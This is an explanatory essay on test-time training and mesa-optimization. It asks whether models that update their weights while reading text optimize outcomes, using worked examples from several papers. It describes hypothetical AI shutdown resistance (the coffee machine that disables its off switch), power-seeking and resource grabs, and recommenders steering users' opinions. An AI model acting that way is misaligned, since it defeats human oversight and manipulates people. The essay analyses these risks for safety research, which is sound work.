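# Optimizing internal parameters versus optimizing outcomes in the world

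## How a model can train itself while it answers, and why that raises a safety question

Test-time training is a family of machine-learning methods in which a model keeps changing some of its own weights while people are using it. Developers of most language models freeze the weights after training, so every user gets the same ones. When a model with test-time training reads a long document, it takes small learning steps on the text as it goes and answers with the updated weights.

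AI safety researchers have worried for years about trained systems that run an optimization process of their own, and a model that trains itself while it answers appears to be one. One view is that the resemblance is shallow, because adjusting internal numbers to predict text better differs in kind from choosing actions for their effects, and the dangers come from choosing actions. How far that view holds depends a good deal on what the updates do.

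### Weights, loss and gradient steps

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Its weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, and a small model by current standards has a few billion of them.

A loss is a number that measures how badly the model did on some data. The usual loss for next-token prediction is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, and zero if the model was certain of the right token.

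Training lowers the loss by gradient steps. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and a gradient step moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla \ell(W_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\nabla \ell$ is its gradient, and $\eta$ (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For example, a model might have a single weight $w$, which starts at 1, and predict $w$ times its input. If the input is 2 and the correct answer is 6, the model predicts 2 and its squared error is 16. The gradient is −16, so a learning rate of 0.05 moves the weight from 1 to 1.8. The prediction is now 3.6 and the squared error is 5.76. Ordinary training does this to all the weights at once, over billions of tokens, and then stops.

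Test-time training continues to train a model after it has gone into use. Nobody needs to supply correct answers, because each token in a text is the correct prediction from the tokens before it. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) points out that a prompt therefore contains many training pairs, each made of some preceding tokens and the token that follows, before the model starts its reply.

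The motive for test-time training is mostly to reduce computation. A standard Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, uses attention, which looks back over a stored record of all earlier tokens for every new one. Recall is close to perfect, but the work per token grows with the length of the text. Recurrent networks instead keep a summary of fixed size, which keeps the work per token constant but means a long text has to be compressed to fit. Test-time training stores that summary in weights and compresses the text by training them.

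### A small loss inside each layer

The layer-wise form came first in its modern shape. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, built a layer whose memory is itself a small model $f$, either a linear map or a two-layer network, with weights $W$. When token $t$ arrives at the layer as a list of numbers $x_t$, the layer multiplies it by three matrices and gets three vectors from it: a key $\theta_K x_t$, a value $\theta_V x_t$ and a query $\theta_Q x_t$. The small model's exercise is to predict the value from the key:

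$$\ell(W; x_t) = \lVert f(\theta_K x_t; W) - \theta_V x_t \rVert^2$$

The one-weight example above is this loss in miniature, with 2 as the key and 6 as the value.

The layer updates first and produces its output second. It takes the step $W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla\ell(W_{t-1}; x_t)$, then feeds the query through the freshly updated model and passes on $z_t = f(\theta_Q x_t; W_t)$. So each token has already left its mark on the weights that process it. (To keep the hardware busy, Sun and colleagues compute gradients for 16 tokens at a time.)

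The model is trained in two loops, one nested in the other. The inner loop is the series of changes to $W$ while the model reads one sequence. The outer loop is the earlier, ordinary training, which sets the three matrices and everything else in the network so that the model predicts text well with the inner loop running. The outer loop therefore also sets what the inner loss measures, because that depends on the key and value matrices, and no engineer specified what those matrices should pick out. Sun and colleagues say the outer loop can be read as selecting the inner loop's task from a family of possible ones.

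Later designs do more optimization in the inner loop. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) replaced the single step on the latest token with a solver that finds the best-fitting linear map for all the keys and values so far, giving older ones less weight. They trained such models with up to a billion parameters.

### One loss for the whole network

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, December 2025) introduced TTT-E2E, a method that drops the separate losses in the layers. At test time, it trains on the next-token loss, measured at the end of the network.

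They explain it with a deliberately silly model, a Transformer with its attention taken out. Such a model can see only the current token when it predicts the next one. Let it read $x_1$ and predict $x_2$. Once $x_2$ has arrived, compute the loss on that prediction and take a gradient step. The weights now carry a trace of $x_1$, and the model uses them to predict $x_3$ from $x_2$, so it has acquired a memory that its architecture does not otherwise provide. In symbols, with CE for cross-entropy:

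$$\ell_t(W) = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_{t-1}; W),\, x_t\big), \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

The outer loop trains the starting weights $W_0$. Ordinary training would look for weights that predict well as they stand. TTT-E2E looks for weights that predict well while the updates are going on, by lowering the average

$$\frac{\ell_1(W_0) + \ell_2(W_1) + \cdots + \ell_T(W_{T-1})}{T}$$

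over many training sequences of length $T$. All the weights in the sum after $W_0$ came out of earlier gradient steps, so working out how the total depends on $W_0$ means taking gradients of gradients. It is expensive, but it matters: in the toy model, starting weights trained without regard to the coming updates did only slightly better than no updates at all.

The real architecture puts some attention back. Each token can attend to a sliding window of about the last 8,000 (8K) tokens, and the model takes one gradient step per 1K tokens, on the average loss over that batch. The window has to be at least as long as the batch, or the model could not attend to some tokens it had not yet trained on. Reading a 128K context thus takes 128 steps. The steps change only the MLP layers (the plain feed-forward networks that alternate with attention) in the last quarter of the blocks. Tandon and colleagues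 found that updating the attention, embedding and normalization layers as well made the outer loop unstable. They also gave each updated block a second MLP that stays fixed, to preserve what the model learned in pre-training. When the model writes at length, it takes the same steps on its own output.

With 3 billion parameters and 164 billion training tokens, TTT-E2E had a slightly lower loss than a full-attention Transformer at every context length up to 128K tokens, and its advantage did not shrink as the context grew. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two well-known recurrent designs, did worse as the text got longer. At 128K, TTT-E2E processed the prompt 2.7 times as fast as full attention. Training on the next-token loss also seems to work better than training on layer-wise losses. At 760 million parameters and 8K context, TTT-E2E reached a loss of 2.805, compared with 2.818 for a model with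 key-value losses and 2.827 for the sliding-window model with no updates.

TTT-E2E is poor at finding a stray fact in a long text because its compression discards details that look irrelevant. On a test that hides a pass-key in 128K tokens, it found the key 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. Training is also 3.4 times slower than for full attention at 8K context, the length at which developers do most of their pre-training.

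Surprisingly, much of TTT-E2E's advantage comes early in the text, and it is present even before the first gradient step, when the two models do exactly the same computation with different weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that a frozen model must be ready for everything that might come up in its context, while theirs needs to be good only at the current batch, because later steps will supply the weights for later text. If so, the outer loop has shaped the starting weights to rely on further training.

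*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends updates of this sort from new architectures to existing language models. The method lets one matrix in each MLP block change during use, and it doesn't require retraining the model from scratch.

### Optimizers within optimizers

A model that learns while it answers is harder to test for safety. Developers normally test a model after freezing its weights, so the model they test is the one users get. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes how continual learning, in which a model keeps updating as it serves people, merges training and deployment into one process. TTT-E2E is a mild case because it starts again from $W_0$ for each new text, but nobody has tested the exact weights that produce the answer at the end of a long document. Any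 source of drift in the weights would cause this problem, whereas the older safety worry is about optimization in particular.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard statement of the distinction between optimizing and being optimized. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through candidates, such as outputs, policies or plans, for those that score high on an objective function the system itself explicitly represents. The definition depends on the system's internal algorithm. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search through anything. The optimizer is whoever designed the cap. Most image classifiers aren't optimizers either, even though training has optimized them to make few errors.

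Gradient descent searches for weights that do well on a task, and it could find a network that solves the task by running a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". The network's own objective is called the mesa-objective.

They had two concerns about such systems. A model could contain a powerful optimization process that its developers never meant to build, and take extreme actions to get a high score. The model could also have the wrong objective. For example, if developers train an agent to reach the doors in a set of mazes and all the doors happen to be red, reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward throughout training. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may use the navigation skills it learned in training to reach a red object instead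 of a door.

### Why scoring by consequences causes concern

A system that pursues the wrong objective in a maze does little harm. People expect worse from capable optimizers because of a particular kind of search, which scores plans by what would happen if the system carried them out.

Suppose a machine's only job is to fetch coffee. It lists possible plans, predicts the outcome of each, and picks the one most likely to get coffee. If it predicts a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way to the shop, the plan "walk to the shop" scores 0.8. The plan "disable the switch, then walk to the shop" scores close to 1, so the machine picks that. It does this without being programmed to survive or fearing being switched off, because being switched off would make it less likely to get coffee. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's phrase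 for this, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and adds that the incentive here lasts only as long as the errand. Broader goals would create longer-lasting incentives.

Resources work the same way. The chess robot in Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) aims only to play good chess, but more computing power and money would improve its chess, so plans to break into computers or rob banks score highly. Nick Bostrom generalized this pattern in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and proves that in a broad class of environments the best policies for randomly chosen rewards tend to head for states with more power.

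How much follows from this is disputed. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) grants that power would help with many goals but denies that this settles what agents will do. He points out that money would help with most of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger premise that a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity, and he finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly concludes that the argument that agents would resist being switched off needs substantial extra assumptions.

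These are good objections to inferring the end of human control from the coffee machine example, but they don't refute the example itself. If a system ranks its plans by predicted results and considers only coffee, it has an incentive to avoid being switched off, because that would stop it from making coffee. The critics doubt that advanced AI systems will be so single-minded, and they may well be right, but nobody in the dispute denies that ranking plans this way would create the incentive.

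### Does the concern carry over?

TTT-E2E fits the 2019 definition of an optimizer fairly well. It searches the possible settings of the MLP weights for ones that score better on an objective the system represents explicitly, the next-token loss. Hubinger and colleagues list learning algorithms as optimizers because these algorithms search through possible weights.

The term "mesa-optimizer" fits less neatly. In the central cases, training produces a search process that nobody designed. Here engineers wrote the gradient steps into the architecture, and training supplied only the starting weights and, in the layer-wise form, the objective. Hubinger and colleagues also discuss "hard-coded optimization", in which the objective is learned and the search is built in, and one of their examples of a learned system that optimizes is a planning network with built-in gradient descent. The layer-wise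 form closely matches hard-coded optimization. TTT-E2E leaves only the starting weights to training, because its inner loss is the same per-token loss that the outer loop averages. There is therefore little room in those updates for an unnoticed error in a learned objective, as in the red-door example.

It is unclear whether the layer-wise form optimizes anything in a meaningful sense. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, retrained such models from scratch with the sign of the inner update flipped, so that every step made the key-value loss worse. The models worked about as well as before. In one language model, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) fell slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. With the original sign, taking extra inner steps lowered the inner loss but hurt performance on the actual task.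 They also show mathematically that a broad class of these layers can be rewritten as a form of linear attention, a simpler operation that mixes information from earlier tokens and that few people would describe as a search. If a layer works just as well when its updates raise the loss, it is hard to say that it is searching for low loss. This result does not apply to TTT-E2E, which Liu and colleagues leave out of their study and whose inner loss is the measure people use to judge language models.

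So at least some models that train themselves while they answer are optimizers in the plain sense of the word. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the word has no general and precise definition, so we shouldn't conclude much from the label. The coffee machine is also an optimizer, and it goes wrong because it scores plans by the future it predicts from them. TTT-E2E instead scores weights by how well they predicted tokens that have already arrived. Does the concern about the coffee machine carry over to TTT-E2E?

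## What is varied, what is scored, and which effects count

The coffee machine and TTT-E2E both move toward candidates that score better, and a coffee machine could use gradient descent to do it, so the method of search doesn't tell them apart. Three questions about an optimization process get closer to the difference:

1. What does it vary: weights, an output or an action?
2. What does it compute the score from: data it has already received, or the predicted or observed results of the thing it varies?
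3. When it makes an update, does it take into account how the thing it varies changes later data?

A prediction-fitting update changes weights and is scored only on how well the model predicts data it has already received. TTT-E2E makes these updates as it reads. Outcome optimization chooses actions, outputs or weights using a score that depends on their results, whether the system has observed those results or only predicts them. The coffee machine does this when it ranks its plans. Both definitions have to include weights, as a small example shows.

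### One weight and one action

A world model predicts the state of the world after an action. In the simplest case, the state and the action $a$ are both numbers, and the model has a single weight $w$ and predicts the state $w \times a$.

Suppose the system has taken the action $a = 1$ and observed the state 2. Its weight is 1.5, so it had predicted 1.5. To fit the weight to what happened, take the squared error and its gradient in $w$:

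$$\ell(w) = (wa - 2)^2, \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dw} = 2a(wa - 2) = 2 \times 1 \times (1.5 - 2) = -1$$

A step of size 0.25 moves $w$ from 1.5 to 1.75. The model now fits the record better, and nothing outside the model has changed.

Planning can use the same model. Let the goal be the state 3, hold the weight at 1.5, and vary the action:

$$J(a) = (wa - 3)^2, \qquad \frac{dJ}{da} = 2w(wa - 3) = 2 \times 1.5 \times (1.5 - 3) = -4.5$$

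A step of size 0.1 moves $a$ from 1 to 1.45, and the predicted state rises from 1.5 to 2.175. If the system then takes that action, the world changes.

So far the example suits anyone who thinks that adjusting weights is harmless and choosing actions is not. But most AI systems choose their actions with weights. Let the action be $a = v \times x$, where $x$ is something the system sees and $v$ is another weight. With $x = 1$ and $v = 1$ the action is 1, as before. Now descend on the same goal loss, varying $v$:

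$$\frac{dJ}{dv} = 2wx(wvx - 3) = 2 \times 1.5 \times 1 \times (1.5 - 3) = -4.5$$

A step of size 0.1 changes both $v$ and the action to 1.45. The arithmetic and the effect on the world are the same as before, though this time the system changed only a weight. If anything, changing the weight has a wider effect, because the action 1.45 happens once, while the new $v$ will affect the response to every later $x$. Training on rewards changes weights in this way.

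The score is therefore a better way to distinguish the two kinds of optimization than whether the thing varied is a weight or an action. The weight $w$ moved toward values that fit a number already observed in the world, while $v$ moved toward values that produced a number somebody wanted.

The derivative in the fitting calculation treats the observed state, 2, as a constant, which is right for a reading already in the log. But if people act on the model's forecasts, the forecasts can shift the next reading, and the next loss then depends on $w$ through both the prediction and the data. Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) describes ordinary supervised learning (training on questions with known answers) as following only the route through the prediction. The gradient improves the answer to the current question and gives no particular credit for making other questions easier. Demski thinks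 we should want this from a learner, because the aim is to "make the map match the territory, not the other way around". Programmers can impose the same restriction by hand with a stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as fixed when computing an update, even though the quantity depends on what the update changes.

These answers describe an update rule, but a model that the rule produces may behave differently. In reply to Demski, the commenter Wei Dai suggested that supervised learning could produce a model with a goal about the memory location where the computer stores the loss, and that the model might overwrite that location once it was capable enough. Another commenter expected training to favor much simpler goals. They disagreed about what training might find, which the answers about the update rule don't settle.

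### Fitting a world model, then planning with it

Robotics researchers run both halves of the one-weight example on real networks. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, use a world model $f_\theta$ that takes a compressed description $z_t$ of what a camera sees, plus an action $a_t$, and predicts the next description. Training varies the weights $\theta$, and planning varies a sequence of $H$ actions:

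$$\min_{\theta}\ \lVert f_\theta(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \min_{a_1,\dots,a_H}\ \lVert \hat z_{H+1} - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2$$

The training and planning losses are both squared distances in the same space, and both are minimized with gradients that run through the same network. In training, $z_{t+1}$ comes from a recording. The planning loss compares $\hat z_{H+1}$, the model's prediction of where the actions will lead, with $z_{\text{goal}}$, the result somebody wants. The system carries out the first few actions of the plan, observes the result, and plans again.

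A planner like this can fail in a way that simple fitting can't, because it searches for plans with good predicted scores and can find ones that score well only because the prediction is wrong. Suppose the world in the small example really doubles every action, which agrees with the one observation. A planner that uses $w = 1.5$ settles on the action 2, with a predicted state of exactly 3 and a loss of zero, but the actual state is 4. Agrawal and colleagues call the difference between the true loss and the predicted loss the model-simulator gap. On a maze task, the gap grew as gradient descent continued, because the predicted loss kept falling while the plans got no closer to the goal in the simulator. The cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences and concentrates on the best ones, had practically no gap.

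Their more successful remedy was to retrain the world model on recorded steps, altered slightly in the direction that most increased the model's error. This makes the planning loss vary more smoothly with the actions. Success on the maze task rose from 68% to 98%, compared with 92% for the cross-entropy method. They also ran the planner's action sequences in the simulator and retrained the world model on the results. That reached 88% on the maze but made no difference on two other tasks.

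Each of these retraining steps is a prediction-fitting update meant to make the planner better at reaching goals. Fitting also changes the plan in the small example. After the fitting step to $w = 1.75$, the best plan is an action of about 1.71, and the world ends up at 3.43 instead of 4. So when a system contains a planner, "it only learns to predict" can be true of the update but still describe the system poorly, because the update also changes how the system acts.

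A stop-gradient also does not show that a system ignores consequences, because that depends on which gradients it blocks. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) introduces a planner that varies both the actions and the imagined states between them, treating each state as a separate variable so that it can work on all of them in parallel. The planner stops gradients through the states that go into the world model, because those gradients behave badly with camera images. It keeps the gradients through the actions, which connect each action to its effects.

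### Refining an answer

Some systems vary neither weights nor actions. An energy-based model takes an input together with a candidate answer and returns one number, the energy, which is low when the two go well together. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, start from a random candidate $\hat y$ and improve it by gradient descent:

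$$\hat y_{i+1} = \hat y_i - \alpha \nabla_{\hat y} E_\theta(x, \hat y_i)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. For text, the candidate is a set of probabilities for the next token. The model can take more steps over a difficult token, or refine several candidates and keep the one with the lowest energy. On text unlike its training data, extra computation improved performance by up to 29%. An ordinary Transformer did not improve with extra passes because it cannot apply them to a single token.

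In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) apply the descent to an internal state instead, and the network produces its answer from the final state. One learned energy guides the refinement and ranks the candidates, and the model stops when the gradient becomes small. Their models solved 99.9% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a hard benchmark. Because the descent can settle on a wrong answer, they had to add a training loss that discourages this.

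The energy is a learned score of the output itself, measuring whether this grid goes with this puzzle. It doesn't fit neatly into either half of the question about scores, because the running model has no observed answer to compare with, and the energy doesn't estimate what will happen after somebody reads the answer. The model therefore searches over outputs, quite extensively for Sudoku, without optimizing outcomes.

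A small change in what the energy scores can turn a procedure for answering questions into one for planning actions. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) uses the same formalism for both. In planning, the energy scores actions or trajectories by their predicted consequences. A developer can add an energy that is low for plausible robot movements to one that is low for reaching a destination, and get a planner without training a new model for the combination. The descent procedure stays the same, so someone would have to inspect the energy, not just the refinement loop, to see the difference.

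### Selection and control

The three questions don't cover whether a process can try things and discard them, but an older distinction does. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) argues that people use "optimizer" for two kinds of process. A selection process builds and scores one candidate after another, then returns a result at the end. Bad candidates along the way only use up time. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, can't work like this because it gets only one path. The missile can't turn left, see how that works out and go back, and every correction affects where it will be when it makes the next one. To say that the missile hits a small target, one has to compare its actual flight with hypothetical ones.

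A chess program acts as a controller in the game, where it has one chance at each move and every move matters, but it chooses each move by selection, examining many continuations and discarding nearly all of them. Demski considers this the best way known to build a powerful controller. He also points out that the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an internal search, so it covers selection but excludes a missile that steers by formula, and he isn't sure it should exclude the missile.

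Test-time training has features of both selection and control. Gradient descent is a standard example of selection, and Demski still counts it as selection when it considers only small changes to the current candidate. But one way he tries to separate selection from control is to ask whether only the final result matters or every intermediate result does. He gives the example of a live website, where you wouldn't want to run gradient descent on a neural network because performance can drop sharply before it improves. TTT-E2E does something very close to that. It predicts with every intermediate setting of the weights, and the outer loop counts the loss at each of them, so the inner loop is a controller by this criterion.

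Another criterion is whether a choice made now changes how good later choices will be. While TTT-E2E reads a document, no weight update can change the next page, so the inner loop looks like selection again. When the model writes, Tandon and colleagues have it train on its own output, one batch at a time, so each update affects the text in the next batch. Whether the same update rule counts as selection therefore depends on where the tokens come from.

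Demski considers evolution a clear case of selection, yet it fails the test about intermediate results. He himself suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system more than two kinds of system. The distinction is still useful for noticing when an intermediate result has consequences. It is little help in judging how dangerous a system is, because a harmless thermostat is a controller and a program that searches for the best plan to rob a bank is doing selection.

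### Searching a map or searching the territory

In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, John Wentworth (2021) thinks the important difference is where the candidates are. For example, you could use a balance scale to find the heaviest rock in a pile, excluding any that outweigh a reference weight. You would pick up each rock in turn, discard it if it is heavier than the reference, and otherwise keep it if it is heavier than the best so far. This is a search in the territory. You could instead weigh every rock first, enter the masses in a spreadsheet, and make the same comparisons there, which would be a search in a map using the same algorithm.

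The spreadsheet takes more work, but you can make it before you know the task and reuse it for others. It also adds ways to fail. The scale may drift during the weighing, the masses may not be precise enough, or you may lose track of which rock belongs to which row. With the balance, only the balance has to work. The planner that aimed for 3 and got 4 failed in the way a spreadsheet can, because it searched without error but the map it searched was wrong.

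It isn't obvious whether test-time training searches the map or the territory. The inner loop measures the current weights against real tokens, without a model of how other weights would perform, so it seems to search the territory. But the weights are also the system's summary of the text, which makes them a map. The inner loop's prediction-fitting update is probably best compared to the stage at which you weigh the rocks and fill in the spreadsheet, since both make a map. Whether anything later searches that map for a plan depends on the rest of the system.

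Some readers of Wentworth's post doubted that the distinction holds. One argued that a map is a physical thing too, so the two searches differ only in where the information is stored. Another thought the distinction was a matter of degree. The objection is fairly strong for neural networks, where the same numbers can be both the map and the thing being adjusted, but weaker for rocks and spreadsheets.

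### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, call a system an agent, roughly, if it would change its policy if it learned that its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would set a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Applying this test doesn't require looking inside the system for a search process.

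The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, compared with 0.3 if it heads left. If the cheese is moved so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts going left once it has learned this over repeated trials. It would also change direction if the ice became slippery enough to send it the wrong way most of the time.

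The formal version also requires that the adaptation disappear if the experimenter cuts the action off from its effects. If the mouse's choice made no difference to where it ended up, the mouse would have no reason to respond to the position of the cheese. This requirement excludes things that change along with the world for some other reason.

It also gives a fairly clear result for a model that reads a document with test-time training. Suppose that people see the model's predictions and react to them, and that an experimenter reverses their reactions. The gradient step on a batch that has already arrived doesn't change. If the new reactions lead to different text later, the weights will adapt to that text, but they would adapt in the same way if the model's output had reached no one and the text had come from somewhere else. The adaptation doesn't depend on the output having effects, so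 it isn't adaptation for the sake of those effects. The small planner passes the test. If we reverse the effect of its action and refit the world model so that $w$ is −1.5, its best action changes from 2 to −2.

The table applies the questions and the distinctions to five systems.

| System | What varies | What the score uses | Counts effects on later data? | Selection or control | Map or territory | Adapts to different effects? |
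|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Heater on or off | Measured temperature against a target | No | Control | Territory | No, though its designers would |
| Chess program | Moves | Predicted positions | Yes, within the game | Control, with selection inside | Map | Yes, if its copy of the rules changes too |
| Test-time training on a document | Weights | Tokens already received | No | Depends on the criterion | Makes a map | No |
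| World-model planner | Actions | Predicted distance to a goal | Yes, as far ahead as it plans | Control, with selection inside | Map | Yes, after refitting |
| Energy-based refinement | An answer | Learned fit with the input | No | Selection | Map | No |

A thermostat is scored on an observed result, but nobody worries about it because it has one fixed response and no means of finding another. Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing the heater with a cooler. The thermostat would keep switching the cooler on when the room is cold, making the room colder. An outcome score becomes a concern when the system can also find new ways to improve it.

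The thermostat together with the process that created it passes the test, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. A policy whose weights are frozen after training generally fails, since it won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but the training process passes. They think that anyone looking for goal-directed behavior will often need to include the process that created a system in their analysis. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a system is safe, because a frozen policy can competently carry out a strategy that training selected for its effects.

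In the layer-wise form of test-time training, the layer just applies its update rule, much like the thermostat, and the outer loop does the adapting. Liu and colleagues found that their models worked as well when the inner steps raised the key-value loss. They explain that the outer loop had adjusted the learned value matrix to compensate for the reversed sign. They could also feed the keys into the updated layer in place of the queries with almost no loss in performance, which would be strange if the layer stored values and looked them up. When a system has two loops, we need to ask separately for each one what is varied, what is scored, and which effects count.

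Whether the inner loop of TTT-E2E is an agent also depends on which effects count. Kenton and colleagues apply their method to an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning in which a network called the critic predicts the reward for each action and the actor takes the action with the best prediction. The critic only predicts, but they classify it as an agent because its predictions affect its accuracy score and it would predict differently if rewards worked differently. By that reasoning, the inner loop is an agent too, with low loss as its goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels depend on which variables the analyst includes in the diagram. The variables that matter for the worry about the coffee machine are outside the computation: later text, people and the off switch. If the diagram includes those and leaves out the loss, the inner loop is not an agent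 while it reads.

The same example shows how a part-by-part analysis can mislead. The actor acts on the critic's output, and together they steer toward states with high reward. Kenton and colleagues describe a reasonable-looking diagram in which the critic is the only agent. Because the critic's only objective is accuracy, the diagram wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state of the world.

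The same problem arises with content recommenders. Recommenders that aim for clicks may push people toward more extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. An earlier proposal tried to remove any incentive to change users' opinions by having the recommender maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues found that whether this works depends on where the user model comes from. If developers fit it to past clicks, as they commonly do, it already reflects how people's opinions shift after they see recommended content. If opinions shifted differently, the user model would be different, and so would the recommendations, so by the test, the recommender is influencing people in a goal-directed way. The user model comes from an ordinary prediction-fitting update, and the steering begins when the recommender uses the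 model's predictions to choose what people see.

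## The argument that the two differ in kind

People who think that fitting predictions is a different kind of thing from optimizing outcomes usually rely on two premises and a conclusion:

1. Behaviors such as resisting shutdown and gathering resources come from scoring options by their consequences in the real world.
2. A prediction-fitting update scores weights only by how well they fit data the model has already received.
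3. So nothing in the update process itself favors seeking power, deceiving people or shaping events.

The coffee machine example shows that scoring plans by their results is enough to create an incentive to disable the switch. This doesn't quite establish the first premise, because the argument depends on the converse, that the incentive doesn't arise without such scoring. Otherwise, a prediction-fitting update could lack this source of trouble but have another.

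As with the robot planners, the conclusion is also true of the update but misleading about the whole machine. Suppose the coffee machine keeps an estimate of how likely people are to switch it off, and disabling the switch is fiddly enough to leave only a 90% chance of getting coffee. The estimate starts at 5%, so walking straight to the shop scores 0.95 and the machine walks. Then it sees people using the switch, and a prediction-fitting update raises the estimate to 20%. Walking now scores 0.8, less than the 0.9 for disabling the switch, so the machine disables it.

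### An optimizer inside a single layer

A clear version of the argument appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2022, in the comments on a post by Lawrence Chan. The post summarized *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, a paper led by von Oswald, who later worked on MesaNet. A model learns in context when examples in its prompt make it better at a task while its weights stay frozen. The paper showed that one attention layer can do this by performing a step of gradient descent.

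One weight is enough to see how. Suppose the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks what goes with 3. Start with $w = 0$ and take one step on half the total squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1. The new weight is $0.1 \times (1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4) = 1$, so the prediction for 3 is 3, halfway to the right answer. For any set of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and any query $x_\star$, the prediction after that step is

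$$\hat y = \Big(\eta \sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\, x_\star \;=\; \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_\star)$$

The first form trains a weight and then uses it. The second form, which has no weight, compares the query with each earlier $x_i$ and adds up the $y_i$ in proportion to the results. An attention layer does the same if you remove the softmax, the nonlinear step that normalizes the comparisons.

An attention layer could implement a step of gradient descent in principle, and *Gradient descent in activation space*, a later LessWrong post, reviews the evidence on whether training produces such a layer. With one layer and no softmax, the trained model and the gradient step respond identically to small changes in the input, which for linear models means they are the same function up to scale. The match is worse for deeper and nonlinear models. Some of the deeper ones did match a modified algorithm called GD++,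 but the post questions this result because the modification gave the researchers extra settings to adjust until the curves agreed. It also points out that a language model's main difficulty with a few-example prompt is working out which question someone is asking, and the toy regression prompts leave no doubt about that. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) similarly observes that most studies claiming a link between in-context learning and gradient descent used synthetic setups, such as restricted Transformers and simplified regression.

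So the paper was weaker evidence about ordinary language models than its title suggests. This matters less for test-time training, where the gradient descent is built in. Either way, the commenters' dispute about what sort of optimizer this would be still applies.

### What the commenters disagreed about

In a comment collected in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, the researcher David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, worried that people would skim Chan's post and miss the headline, "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another commenter replied that this was only technically true, because much of what people fear from optimizers, such as power-seeking, depends on the function they optimize. Unless that function scores outputs by their predicted real-world consequences, much of the usual discussion doesn't apply.

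Chan objected that the 2019 definition never required this, since it allows any objective. He thought reserving the word "optimizer" for power-seeking consequentialists (systems that choose actions by their consequences) would be a bad idea, because that would also exclude ordinary gradient descent on a network's weights. He agreed that the Transformers in the paper weren't seeking power.

The critic knew the definition but thought it missed most of the danger. A model might contain something that minimizes $(x^2-2)^2$, but that hardly matters, because "most functions are perfectly safe to optimize." This one is safe because the search covers only numbers, and it stops at the square root of 2 or its negative. Breaking into a data center would help compute more decimal places, but it is not a value of $x$, so the search can't evaluate it. Only a system that searches over plans and predicts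 how each would turn out could consider breaking in.

That explanation applies only partly to TTT-E2E, whose candidates are settings of a language model's weights. Some of those settings would make the model write manipulative text, so the list of candidates doesn't rule much out. The score protects the update because it doesn't count what the manipulation would achieve. A setting that would make the model manipulative is chosen only if it predicts the received tokens better.

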